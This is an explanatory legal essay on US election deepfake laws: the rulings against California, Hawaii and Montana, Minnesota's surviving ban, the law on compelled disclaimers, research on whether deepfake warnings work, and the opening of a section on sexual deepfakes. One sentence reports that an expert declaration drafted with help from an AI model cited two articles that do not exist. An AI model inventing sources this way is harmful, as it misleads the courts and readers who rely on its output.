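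| Harm required | "Reasonably likely" harm to a candidate, or to confidence in the result | None beyond a risk | None | None |
| Who may act | Officials, candidates and any recipient | Officials, the person shown, candidates and groups representing voters | Prosecutors; the person shown and injured candidates may seek an injunction | State officials, including on a candidate's complaint |
| Parody exemption | Only with a label | None | None | Yes |
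| Penalty | Damages, legal fees and court orders | Usually a petty misdemeanour; also fines and damages | Usually up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine; a convicted candidate can lose the office | Civil and criminal |
| Outcome | Struck down in August 2025; on appeal | Struck down in January 2026 | Still enforceable | Blocked in September 2026, for two plaintiffs only |

California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so a decision in California's appeal would bind the trial judges in the other two states.

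### California's law and the Harris video

Christopher Kohls challenged AB 2839 together with the satire site The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez, who sits on a federal trial court in California, ruled for them without a trial.

He found three kinds of discrimination in the statute. It was content-based because it covered only certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It favoured one viewpoint because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that made her look heroic. It also treated some speakers better than others. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, for example, and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages.

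The finding of viewpoint discrimination damaged the state's case most. California argued that under *Moody v. NetChoice* the law should survive unless its unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time an official applies it, so it has no constitutional applications to weigh. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks. He added that AB 2839 would fail the weighing test anyway.

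California also compared AB 2839 to traditional defamation and fraud law. Mendez answered that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and be injured, while AB 2839 required neither. Defamation law covers damage to reputation, but AB 2839 also covered damage to "electoral prospects", and the damage only had to be "reasonably likely".

His point about likely harm is weaker than it looks, because a defamation plaintiff who proves actual malice can sometimes recover damages without proving a specific loss, and AB 2839 required a similar kind of malice. His argument about who could sue is stronger. Only the person defamed can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let anyone who received a deepfake sue whoever made or republished it, so a politician's supporters could have filed many lawsuits against a satirist.

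The law therefore faced strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections from deepfakes. The legislature had cited examples, including the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote. The state's expert added that deepfakes can confuse people into not voting.

California lost because it had not proved that less restrictive measures would fail. It was not enough that a ban was easier. Mendez thought that public figures could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and that fact-checkers could correct many fakes. The state had not shown that it explored such alternatives before restricting speech.

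The judge also held that the law was too vague. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please her supporters and alienate other voters, so nobody can say in advance whether it will harm her prospects. The state's lawyer took no position when he asked whether the law covered the Harris video, which is strong evidence of vagueness because that video had prompted the lawsuit. But his reasoning applies much better to harm to "electoral prospects" than to harm to "reputation", which juries have assessed in libel cases for centuries.

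The California Attorney General's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) argued that a voter could have concluded the Harris video was real. The state later argued that the plaintiffs had nothing to fear because parody does not purport to be an authentic record. Mendez rejected that argument because ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' work for real footage.

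This part of Mendez's opinion is hard to reconcile with the defamation cases. In *Farah v. Esquire*, some readers believed the joke, but the court still held that a reasonable reader would not. AB 2839 also referred to a reasonable person, so a few confused viewers should not have been enough to bring a parody under the law. Mendez may have been thinking of a different mistake, since people who laughed at the script might still have believed that they were hearing Harris's own voice. He read the statute to cover media that seemed authentic only "in some respect". If that reading is right, the law covered a great deal of parody that no court would call defamatory.

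The injunction is narrower than the opinion because it only stops state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs. Other Californians can cite the ruling, but a state court would not have to follow it if a candidate or viewer sued them.

### Hawaii and the risk of harm

Hawaii's Act 191 avoided some of California's mistakes but still lost in court. It covered fakes that support a candidate as well as those that oppose one, so it did not openly favour a viewpoint.

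The Babylon Bee sued again, joined by Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics and religion. She wanted to share an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor, Josh Green, and AI images of Green holding signs with messages such as "Free speech is cancelled". The court ruled on January 30, 2026, three days before the law's restrictions were due to resume for the election year.

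In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park found that Hawaii's election deepfake law discriminated by content and speaker. She thought it would also favour a viewpoint in practice, because candidates would not sue over deepfakes that helped them. She applied strict scrutiny. Because she was unsure whether *Iancu* covers viewpoint-neutral laws, she also weighed the law's constitutional applications against its unconstitutional ones under *Moody*.

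Park's main objection was to the word "risk". California's law had required that harm be likely, but under Act 191 a person could break the law by recklessly disregarding a risk that a post would hurt a candidate or change how people voted. Nearly all political speech is meant to change how people vote, so this requirement excluded very little. Park called the risk "speculative and unquantifiable" and worried that officials would assess it according to their own politics.

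Other definitions made the law even broader. It covered any alteration by "digital technology", which it did not define, and any communication that identified a candidate even "by implication". At the hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that the law applied to a direct message that only one person saw.

The state also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was defamation, because a law that mostly punishes unprotected speech should do well under *Moody*. Park used the concession against the state, reasoning that if defamation law already covers these fakes, Hawaii does not need another law against them. Any state faces this difficulty, because to pass the weighing test it has to show that its statute mostly covers speech that is already punishable, and to pass strict scrutiny it has to show that existing law leaves a serious gap.

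The image of Trump endorsing Green shows where the gap might be. It could lose a Democrat votes in Hawaii, but it hardly defames him, because being endorsed by a president is not disgraceful. Park thought that O'Brien's images would easily convince a reasonable viewer. If so, the endorsement image is not the kind of parody that was protected in the Hustler and Dallas Observer cases, where readers could tell that the events never happened. O'Brien still has a strong First Amendment argument, because *Alvarez* protects many outright lies. But Park mostly discusses satire and says little about why the Constitution should protect a convincing fake endorsement.

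Park barred the state from enforcing Act 191 against anyone, and the parties later settled.

### The experts on counterspeech

Both rulings depended partly on counterspeech, the idea that false statements should be answered with true ones. Both states relied on an expert named Alvarez (not the defendant in *United States v. Alvarez*), who testified that deepfakes are realistic and "sticky", and that they spread too fast for officials to correct them.

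In California, the plaintiffs' expert, Ayers, described Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and Grok, X's chatbot, as "scalable solutions" that people were already using. In Hawaii, another expert, Lucas, testified that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces the spread of misinformation. She also argued that deepfakes are not a special case, because written falsehoods are also convincing and persistent and spread quickly.

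Neither side seems to have measured how many voters still believe a particular kind of fake after a correction. Lucas's comparison with written falsehoods does not answer that question. If written lies are just as hard to correct, deepfakes may not deserve special treatment, but corrections could still fail against both. Community Notes cannot correct a robocall or a leaflet. Alvarez's evidence that deepfakes spread quickly does not show that a ban would stop them, since an anonymous or foreign maker may ignore it.

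The experts agreed more about education. Alvarez accepted that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot a deepfake, but he was concerned that teaching them would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". Park is right about the law, but a literacy campaign that takes years will not help a candidate whose fake confession appears on the Friday before the vote.

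Hawaii had a reasonable complaint about how Park handled this evidence. A judge who decides a case without a trial is not supposed to weigh conflicting testimony. Park acknowledged this rule but still found, "despite the competing evidence", that counterspeech was a workable alternative. A trial might have been fairer on that question, but the law would probably still have failed. The state offered no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate. Its legislative record did not show that anyone had considered alternatives, or that legislators had considered any example of a deepfake that had affected an election, in Hawaii or elsewhere.

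Minnesota's evidence included a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration, which Hancock had drafted with help from an AI model, cited two articles that do not exist, and the trial judge refused to consider it.

### The pride flag mailers

The people who challenged the laws in California and Hawaii were worried about future enforcement. In Montana, officials had already opened an investigation.

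Before the 2026 primary, Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sent out mailers with AI-altered photographs of sitting legislators. Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that two lawmakers running in Republican primaries complained of hundreds of mailers that showed them waving a pride flag and wearing a pronoun button. The committee meant the images to criticise their votes on gender-related bills. Another image attacked a vote to raise fuel taxes by showing money pouring out of a petrol pump.

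Three candidates filed complaints with the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, under SB 25. The law requires a disclaimer on AI-made campaign material intended to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters. Gallus wrote to the committee in April to say he was investigating, and the committee sued in May.

The law exempts satire and parody, but Gallus did not apply the exemption until August 20, the day before a federal court hearing. He said that the "humorous or outlandish" images fell "squarely" within it and that he would dismiss all three complaints. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) suggested that he was trying to avoid a ruling. The institute represents Bartel, so it had reason to interpret the timing unfavorably, but the complaints had been open for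 about four months and the primary was over.

Judge Susan Watters decided that Gallus's promise did not end the case. On September 16 she held that SB 25 was probably unconstitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Her reasons were much like those of Mendez and Park. She found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint, and that it was not narrowly tailored to the compelling interest in protecting elections.

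The mailers are a harder case than Gallus's description suggests. A petrol pump that spouts money is obviously a cartoon, but legislators do wave pride flags, and a voter who glanced at the altered photograph could easily have thought it showed a real event. KTVQ, a Billings television station, quoted the law's main sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, as saying that the makers had "started with a real image of the candidates". She also pointed out that her law only required a disclosure and did not stop anyone from sending the mailers.

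A voter who believed the photograph would be wrong about what the legislator had worn or carried, but she might not be far wrong about his politics if he had voted as the mailer claimed. If he had voted the other way, the picture would have misled her about something that matters in a primary. To distinguish these cases, a regulator would have to decide whether the flag fairly summarizes his voting record, a contested question that voters are supposed to decide.

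The dispute also shows the limits of a parody exemption, which protected the committee only after it had hired lawyers and answered complaints from the politicians it had mocked. A regulator who could dismiss complaints about obvious satire within days would remove much of this burden, but would be less able to help with images like the pride flag photograph, where the joke is not obvious to everyone.

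Watters barred officials from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee, which allowed them to run the advertisements they had planned for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). She did not extend this protection to anyone else, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court said that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Another committee with similar mailers would have to rely on Gallus's view of satire or file its own lawsuit.

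### Minnesota and the obvious parodist

Minnesota's law is the only one of the four that no court has blocked, though it is in some ways the harshest. Violators can go to jail, the law has no parody exemption, and a disclaimer is not a defence.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law in September 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction. The district court denied it, and a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) excerpts the panel's opinion, written by Chief Judge Steven Colloton.

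Franson lost because she waited until 16 months after the legislature passed the law to ask for an injunction. Colloton wrote that the delay undercut the "sense of urgency that ordinarily accompanies a motion for preliminary relief", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). This reason has nothing to do with free speech, and a plaintiff who sues promptly can avoid it.

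Kohls lost because he lacked standing. A recording is a deepfake under the Minnesota law only if a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls labels his videos as parody and says they are obvious jokes. The courts accepted this description and concluded that the law does not cover his videos, so he has no injury.

So the same man with the same video could challenge the law in California but not in Minnesota, partly because the judges read the two statutes differently. Mendez looked at the viewers who had been fooled, while the Minnesota courts looked at the label and the absurdity of the script. The Minnesota reading is closer to the defamation cases and is probably the better reading of a reasonable-person test.

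To challenge an election deepfake law, a satirist has to argue that people might believe her jokes, and that argument could be used against her later. An honest parodist who insists that everyone gets the joke has a weaker case than one who admits that some people will not. In Hawaii, The Babylon Bee submitted examples of people who had mistaken its articles for news. O'Brien went further and declared that she intended to persuade people not to vote for Green, or was reckless about whether she would.

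Kohls lost on standing, but the ruling gives him some protection because he can cite it if anyone tries to prosecute him over a similar video. It is less useful to people whose satire is subtler, or who share his video without the label, as Elon Musk did. They cannot be sure whether the law applies to them, and they may decide to keep quiet.

The February decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and the case continues. Six months later, in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge Stras applied strict scrutiny to a Minnesota law against lies about voting and objected that political opponents could use it to harass a speaker. That is bad news for the state, because its deepfake law lets a candidate who is merely "likely to be injured" ask a court to stop the speech. If a plaintiff with standing gets the constitutional question heard, Minnesota will have to explain why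 its ban is necessary when 28 states require only a warning.

### The platforms and New Mexico

X may be that plaintiff. It sued Minnesota in April 2025, in *X Corp. v. Ellison*, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for users' posts. Because X hosts millions of political posts and does not know which ones a jury would find believable, it can argue that it faces a real threat of prosecution without calling any particular post deceptive.

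Another California law, AB 2655, has already failed under Section 230. It would have required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates close to an election. Mendez struck it down in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, reported that he relied on Section 230 and did not address the free speech arguments. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

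A victory for the platforms under Section 230 would not help creators like Kohls, because the statute does not protect people who make the content. Congress could also undo it by amending Section 230, while a First Amendment ruling would be much harder to reverse. The AB 2655 decision means that a state may be unable to make platforms remove deepfakes even if it writes a constitutional law against the people who create them.

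The Babylon Bee has meanwhile brought a third challenge, this one to New Mexico's HB 182, which requires a disclaimer on advertisements that contain "materially deceptive media". In its *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed in August, the Bee asked a federal court to stop the State Ethics Commission from enforcing the law in general or, failing that, against the Bee's own work. New Mexico is in the Tenth Circuit, so the case could eventually reach a third appeals court.

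### The best case for the states

The states have lost badly in the Ninth Circuit's trial courts, but some of their arguments are better than those results suggest.

The states can fairly say that their laws were aimed at deception. Three of the four laws apply only if a reasonable person would believe the fake, which ought to exclude most satire. After Mendez first suspended AB 2839, a spokesman for Gavin Newsom told Fortune (2024) that satire was alive and well in California, "even for those who miss the punchline". But the statute required a label on parody that looked authentic. A state could remove that requirement and keep the reasonable-person test.

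A stronger argument is that defamation suits can be slow. Mendez and Park both listed them among the alternatives, but the case over the Dallas Observer's article took almost five years. If the fake confession in case C appeared without its caption a few days before the election, the mayor might win damages long after she had lost her job.

A faster remedy usually means an order that stops the speech before a court has fully examined it. Judges distrust such orders even more than they distrust damages, and with good reason, because a candidate who could block a video for the last week of a campaign would not care much if she lost the case a month later. A state could instead let officials bring a quick case to have a recording publicly declared fake, and leave any punishment until after the vote. But that would still involve a government body in a campaign dispute.

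The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, offered California another argument in a friend-of-the-court brief that compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating government officials and misappropriating a person's image and likeness. Both comparisons are useful, because a police impostor is guilty before he causes any harm and the mattress shop in case D is liable even if nobody believes its advertisement. A voter deceived by a fake candidate is misled about who is speaking, which is a narrower falsehood than most political lies and easier to check.

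But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws. A fake police officer uses the authority of the office to make people obey, while most deepfakes of candidates are only meant to change opinions. Likeness law mainly restricts commercial uses and allows political commentary. EPIC's comparison would support a law against pretending to speak for a candidate, such as a fake message in which she withdraws from the race. It gives much less support to a ban on every realistic fake that might cost her votes.

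### The narrower laws that judges suggested

Mendez did not think that every election deepfake law was doomed. He suggested several ways in which California could have written a narrower one.

It could have limited punishment to falsehoods that cause an injury the law already recognises, such as those that actually interfere with voting or that coerce or intimidate voters. The Biden robocalls might qualify if prosecutors could find people who stayed home because of them, but that could be hard to prove, as Douglass Mackey's trial showed.

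California could also have limited the law to checkable facts about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Hawaii already has an election fraud law of this kind, which forbids knowingly publishing false information about when and how to vote, or about whether a candidate has withdrawn. The plaintiffs cited it as a better alternative to Act 191. Such a law would cover the robocall in case A, but it might still be at risk in the Eighth Circuit after Stras's ruling.

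A third possibility was to let only candidates harmed by unprotected speech sue, as in defamation. Park mentioned a similar amendment for Hawaii. Such a limit would stop partisans from filing complaints about jokes, and it would have removed one of Mendez's strongest objections to AB 2839. It would also make the law so similar to defamation that a legislature might gain little by passing it, unless it offered a practical advantage, such as a faster trial or a fixed minimum award.

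Finally, Mendez suggested that the state could respond with its own speech, by funding AI education campaigns or forming committees to combat false election content. These measures restrict nobody's speech, but they too can be partisan. A committee that corrected fakes of the governor more readily than fakes of her opponent would soon lose the public's trust.

None of the narrower laws that Mendez described would cover O'Brien's image of Trump endorsing Green. The image does not misstate a voting procedure or intimidate anyone, and it probably does not defame Trump. To punish convincing fakes of that kind, a legislature would need a broader law and the evidence about corrections that California and Hawaii lacked.

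## Labels and disclaimers

A state worried about Dawn O'Brien's fake picture of Trump endorsing Josh Green can require a notice that the endorsement never happened instead of banning the picture. Twenty-eight states have taken roughly this approach to election deepfakes. O'Brien can still post the picture, and the notice keeps viewers from believing the endorsement was real. A label also works faster than a fact-check because people see it together with the picture, at least until someone crops it out.

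Satirists reply that the notice changes their message and, as The Onion argued in the Novak case, spoils the joke. O'Brien also planned to post an image of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Hawaii's law would have made her label that image too or risk a penalty. Hoaxers could also complain that a label ruins the effect, but the effect they want is to deceive people.

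### When the government may require a disclosure

The government usually has no more power to compel speech than to restrict it. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. The same principle covers accurate factual statements. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they had recently collected reached charities. One reason was that many donors would hang up before the fundraiser could explain the figure. Laws that compel speech in this way normally face strict scrutiny.

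Advertisers get less protection against required disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under the *Zauderer* test, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

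The Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a challenge by centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. California required licensed centres to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. That rule failed even under *Zauderer*, because a billboard with the words "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

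Courts review disclosure rules for campaign advertising under a separate test called exacting scrutiny. It requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the case that let corporations spend freely on elections, eight of the nine justices applied this test and upheld a rule that certain political advertisements must name whoever is responsible for them, on screen for at least four seconds.

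A deepfake label could fall under any of these tests, depending on the recording it is attached to. On the mattress advertisement in case D, it would be an ordinary commercial disclosure, because whether the mayor recorded the message is a simple fact about the shop's own advertisement. On a paid campaign advertisement, it resembles the sponsor's name in *Citizens United*, since voters who hear a candidate's voice assume the message comes from her. But unlike a sponsor's name, a deepfake label contradicts what viewers are seeing. The closest precedent for a label on an unpaid comedy video is *Riley*, because the speaker has to include a fact that may drive away her audience.

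### The label rules in California and Hawaii

California's AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a notice that it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other in the video. Christopher Kohls said the notice would fill the whole frame of the Harris video. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed when he suspended the law in October 2024. He thought such a notice was too burdensome even under the tests for commercial and campaign disclosures.

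The US District Court for the Eastern District of California returned to disclaimers in its final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The court wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke" and cited a case in which the Ninth Circuit had rejected a San Francisco rule requiring a warning label to fill 20 percent of an advertisement.

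California had asked the judge to apply exacting scrutiny, a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, which the Supreme Court used in *Citizens United* to uphold required disclaimers on political advertisements. He refused because humorists work in an "explicitly creative context", and because he thought that any law compelling non-commercial speech faces strict scrutiny, even if its only purpose is transparency. His first reason is convincing, but the second is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*.

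Hawaii's disclaimer exemption was open to every election deepfake, satirical or not, but its formatting rules were just as demanding. Anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original, so a satirist who reworked a candidate's advertisement would have had to direct viewers to that advertisement. Judge Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii quoted Mendez's line about killing the joke and found that the notice would change the "content, intended effect, and message" of the plaintiffs' speech. She did not consider whether a smaller notice would be acceptable.

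Neither state literally ordered creators to add a label, because they could leave it out and risk the penalties. Mendez thought satirists would feel compelled to add it anyway. That seems right, because anyone who received an unlabelled video could sue.

### Whether a smaller label would survive

In 2024 Mendez wrote that California's labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". He left one of them in force, finding it "reasonable and not unduly burdensome" to require a spoken notice in audio recordings at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between.

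In 2025 the judge struck that rule down too, because it applied only to candidates who posted deepfakes of themselves. The state also asked him to delete the font-size requirement for satire labels and keep the rest of the labeling requirement. He refused because, with the ban gone, the law would have required labels from comedians but not from hoaxers.

A state could avoid these objections by requiring a modest label on every realistic fake of a candidate. But even a small caption can give away a joke's punchline, so the legislature could exempt obvious satire and let other creators put the notice at the end. Even that may not be enough, since Montana's disclaimer law exempted parody and still lost in court in September. I expect a short notice to have the best chance of surviving a court challenge on paid campaign advertisements, because *Citizens United* gives the state a precedent, and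 the worst chance on ordinary users' posts. The Babylon Bee's challenge to New Mexico's disclaimer law may be an early test.

### What viewers believe after a warning

Smaller labels are easier to defend in court, but they are also easier to miss, so they may help voters less. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested disclaimers on a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. Large type reduced viewers' trust, while many viewers did not notice small type, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

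Even people who read a clear warning do not fully disregard a fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, two of them with a fake confession much like the one in case C. In the second, 275 Americans saw a video of a fictional local official, John Carter. Some watched a genuine recording of an actor admitting, as Carter, that he had taken a bribe. Others watched a deepfake of the same scene with a different actor's face. A control group watched a version in which background noise hid the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The control group's average was −0.29, and the table shows the other groups' averages.

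| Warning before the video | Real video | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| This video has been flagged as a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's effect. But people who received it still rated Carter guiltier than the control group did, by 0.6 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized difference. Some of them did not believe the warning. But even among the 47 people who saw the deepfake after either warning and accepted that it was fake, 45 percent still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty.

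The third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. The share who believed her guilty because of the video fell from 88 percent without a warning to 56 percent with one.

These results may exaggerate the problem. Participants knew nothing about Carter except what the researchers showed them, and some may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Voters usually have other information about a real mayor. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

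*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. In the video, a deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. The warning lowered guilt ratings, accounting for about 13 percent of their variation in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second, after allowing for the other factors tested. Warned participants still thought the politician guiltier than people who had not seen the video. The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, so a caption in a busy feed would probably have less effect.

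A fuller explanation of the deception may work better, but a campaign advertisement has no room for one. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. After the researchers explained the deception, a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories.

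A state defending a deepfake ban could cite this research to challenge the assumption in the California and Hawaii rulings that corrections would work well enough. The research also weakens the argument for labels, since a label is a correction. A judge could reasonably answer that a label that removes more than half of the effect and leaves the speech in place is still better than a ban.

### "Made with AI" and "this did not happen"

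A label can disclose that someone used AI or that the event never took place, and the first does not imply the second. A candidate who uses a clone of her own voice in her advertisement has used AI, but she endorses every word. The AAPC study's disclaimer, "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", would be true of both her advertisement and a fake bribe confession. The notice Hawaii required was more useful because it had to state that the appearance, speech or conduct "did not occur".

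Knowing that AI was involved may not change anyone's mind, and often it should not. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about its author. The message was about equally persuasive in every group. That is sensible, because an argument is no better or worse for having been written by AI. Knowing that AI was involved should matter more for a confession, which is evidence only if the person really made it.

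As in case C, though, viewers who know that a confession is staged may still suspect that the accusation is true, which could explain some of the guilty ratings for Carter. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad may leave "negative emotions" even in voters who know the advertisement is synthetic.

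The wording of a label also matters to satirists. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, describes earlier research in which people understood "AI generated" correctly but took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that the content was intentionally misleading. California and Hawaii both required creators to disclose that their work was manipulated. A satirist could fairly object that this disclosure comes close to admitting deceit and is not the kind of neutral fact that *Zauderer* allows the government to require.

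### The cost to honest speakers and true content

In the AAPC study, approval of the candidate's message fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, even on a version of the advertisement made without AI. Campaigns & Elections did not report how many people took part, and political consultants have an interest in lighter rules. But researchers at New York University had also found that labels hurt candidates who use AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

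Labels may harm commercial advertisers less. A test of four kinds of label on 900 Americans found no decline in video ad performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. Perhaps viewers are more likely to suspect a trick when someone wants their vote. If so, a label law puts campaigns that obey it at a disadvantage to dishonest rivals that ignore it.

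Labels can also make people doubt true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which labels on AI-made images reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were accurate. In an experiment with 433 people who read short science texts, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made correct texts less credible and false ones more credible.

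A guilty politician could benefit from a false claim that a real video is a deepfake. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely described a genuine confession as a deepfake in an experiment, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that he worries more about people dismissing real recordings as fake than about people believing fake ones.

Labelling some images may also make unlabelled ones more credible. In the experiments with news posts, people who had seen labels on some images thought the unlabelled ones more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found the same in Germany with posts designed to look like Instagram's. The increase was about one-fifth the size of the label's direct effect on the images that carried it. This small effect could matter if most fakes have no label.

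### Marks inside the file

Developers can also mark a file as AI-made with provenance marks, which are machine-readable signals such as metadata or an invisible watermark in the picture or sound. The audience sees no label unless a platform reads the mark and chooses to add one, so the mark itself does not spoil a joke.

In practice, platforms fail to read many marks. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61 percent of the uploads that carried standard marks. They also commonly stripped the marks, so anyone who downloaded and reposted a file might pass on an unmarked copy. The researchers then had experts examine 500 public posts on subjects where false content could do wide harm. Only 33 percent of the deepfakes they identified had a platform label, and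 the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Like a "made with AI" label, a mark records only how someone made a file, not whether the event it shows happened.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires both marks and visible labels. Providers of generative AI must mark their output, though systems already on the market have until December 2 to comply, and people who make deepfakes in a professional capacity must disclose them. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure need only be made in a way that does not hamper the audience's enjoyment. A US state that copied this rule would not require a notice as large as the one California wanted on the Harris video, but it would still have to persuade a court that it may compel a satirist to include any notice.

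## Sexual deepfakes

Labels help victims of sexual deepfakes much less. Suppose a man makes a realistic nude image of a colleague, writes "AI" across it and sends it to everyone in their office. Nobody thinks she posed for it, so she would probably lose a defamation case. But her colleagues have still seen what looks like her naked body, and she has to keep working with them.

A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake has lost some of her sexual privacy and dignity, including control over who sees her body, or a convincing copy of it, in a sexual setting. A law that protects this interest applies whether or not anyone believed the image was real, so it avoids the disputes over whether viewers were confused that have arisen under election laws. But its defenders must explain why the government may punish speech that misleads nobody, and their best precedents concern real photographs and videos.

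### Four rulings on real images

Between 2018 and 2021, the highest courts for criminal cases in Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Texas upheld laws against sharing intimate images without the consent of the person shown.

According to Justia's *Vermont v. VanBuren*, Rebekah VanBuren got into a man's Facebook account, found nude photographs that another woman had sent him, and posted them publicly. The Illinois Supreme Court's *The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin* (2019) concerns a woman who learned through a shared account that a neighbour was sending her fiancé nude pictures. After the couple separated, he told relatives that she was crazy, and she replied with a letter enclosing four of the pictures. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v Casillas* (2020), Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's login to obtain a video of her having sex with another man, then sent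 it to 44 people and posted it online. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Ex Parte Jordan Bartlett Jones* (2021) arose from a charge that Jones had disclosed a photograph of a naked woman and revealed who she was.

| Case | Level of scrutiny | What the defendant must know about consent | Purpose to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. VanBuren* (Vermont) | Strict | Knows that the person does not consent | The statute required it, or a profit motive; the court left open whether the Constitution does |
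| *People v. Austin* (Illinois) | Intermediate | Knows or should know | Not necessary |
| *State v. Casillas* (Minnesota) | Strict | Knows or reasonably should know | Not necessary, but an intent to harass makes the crime a felony |
| *Ex parte Jones* (Texas) | Strict | Knows, or consciously disregards a substantial risk | Not necessary, but the disclosure must cause harm |

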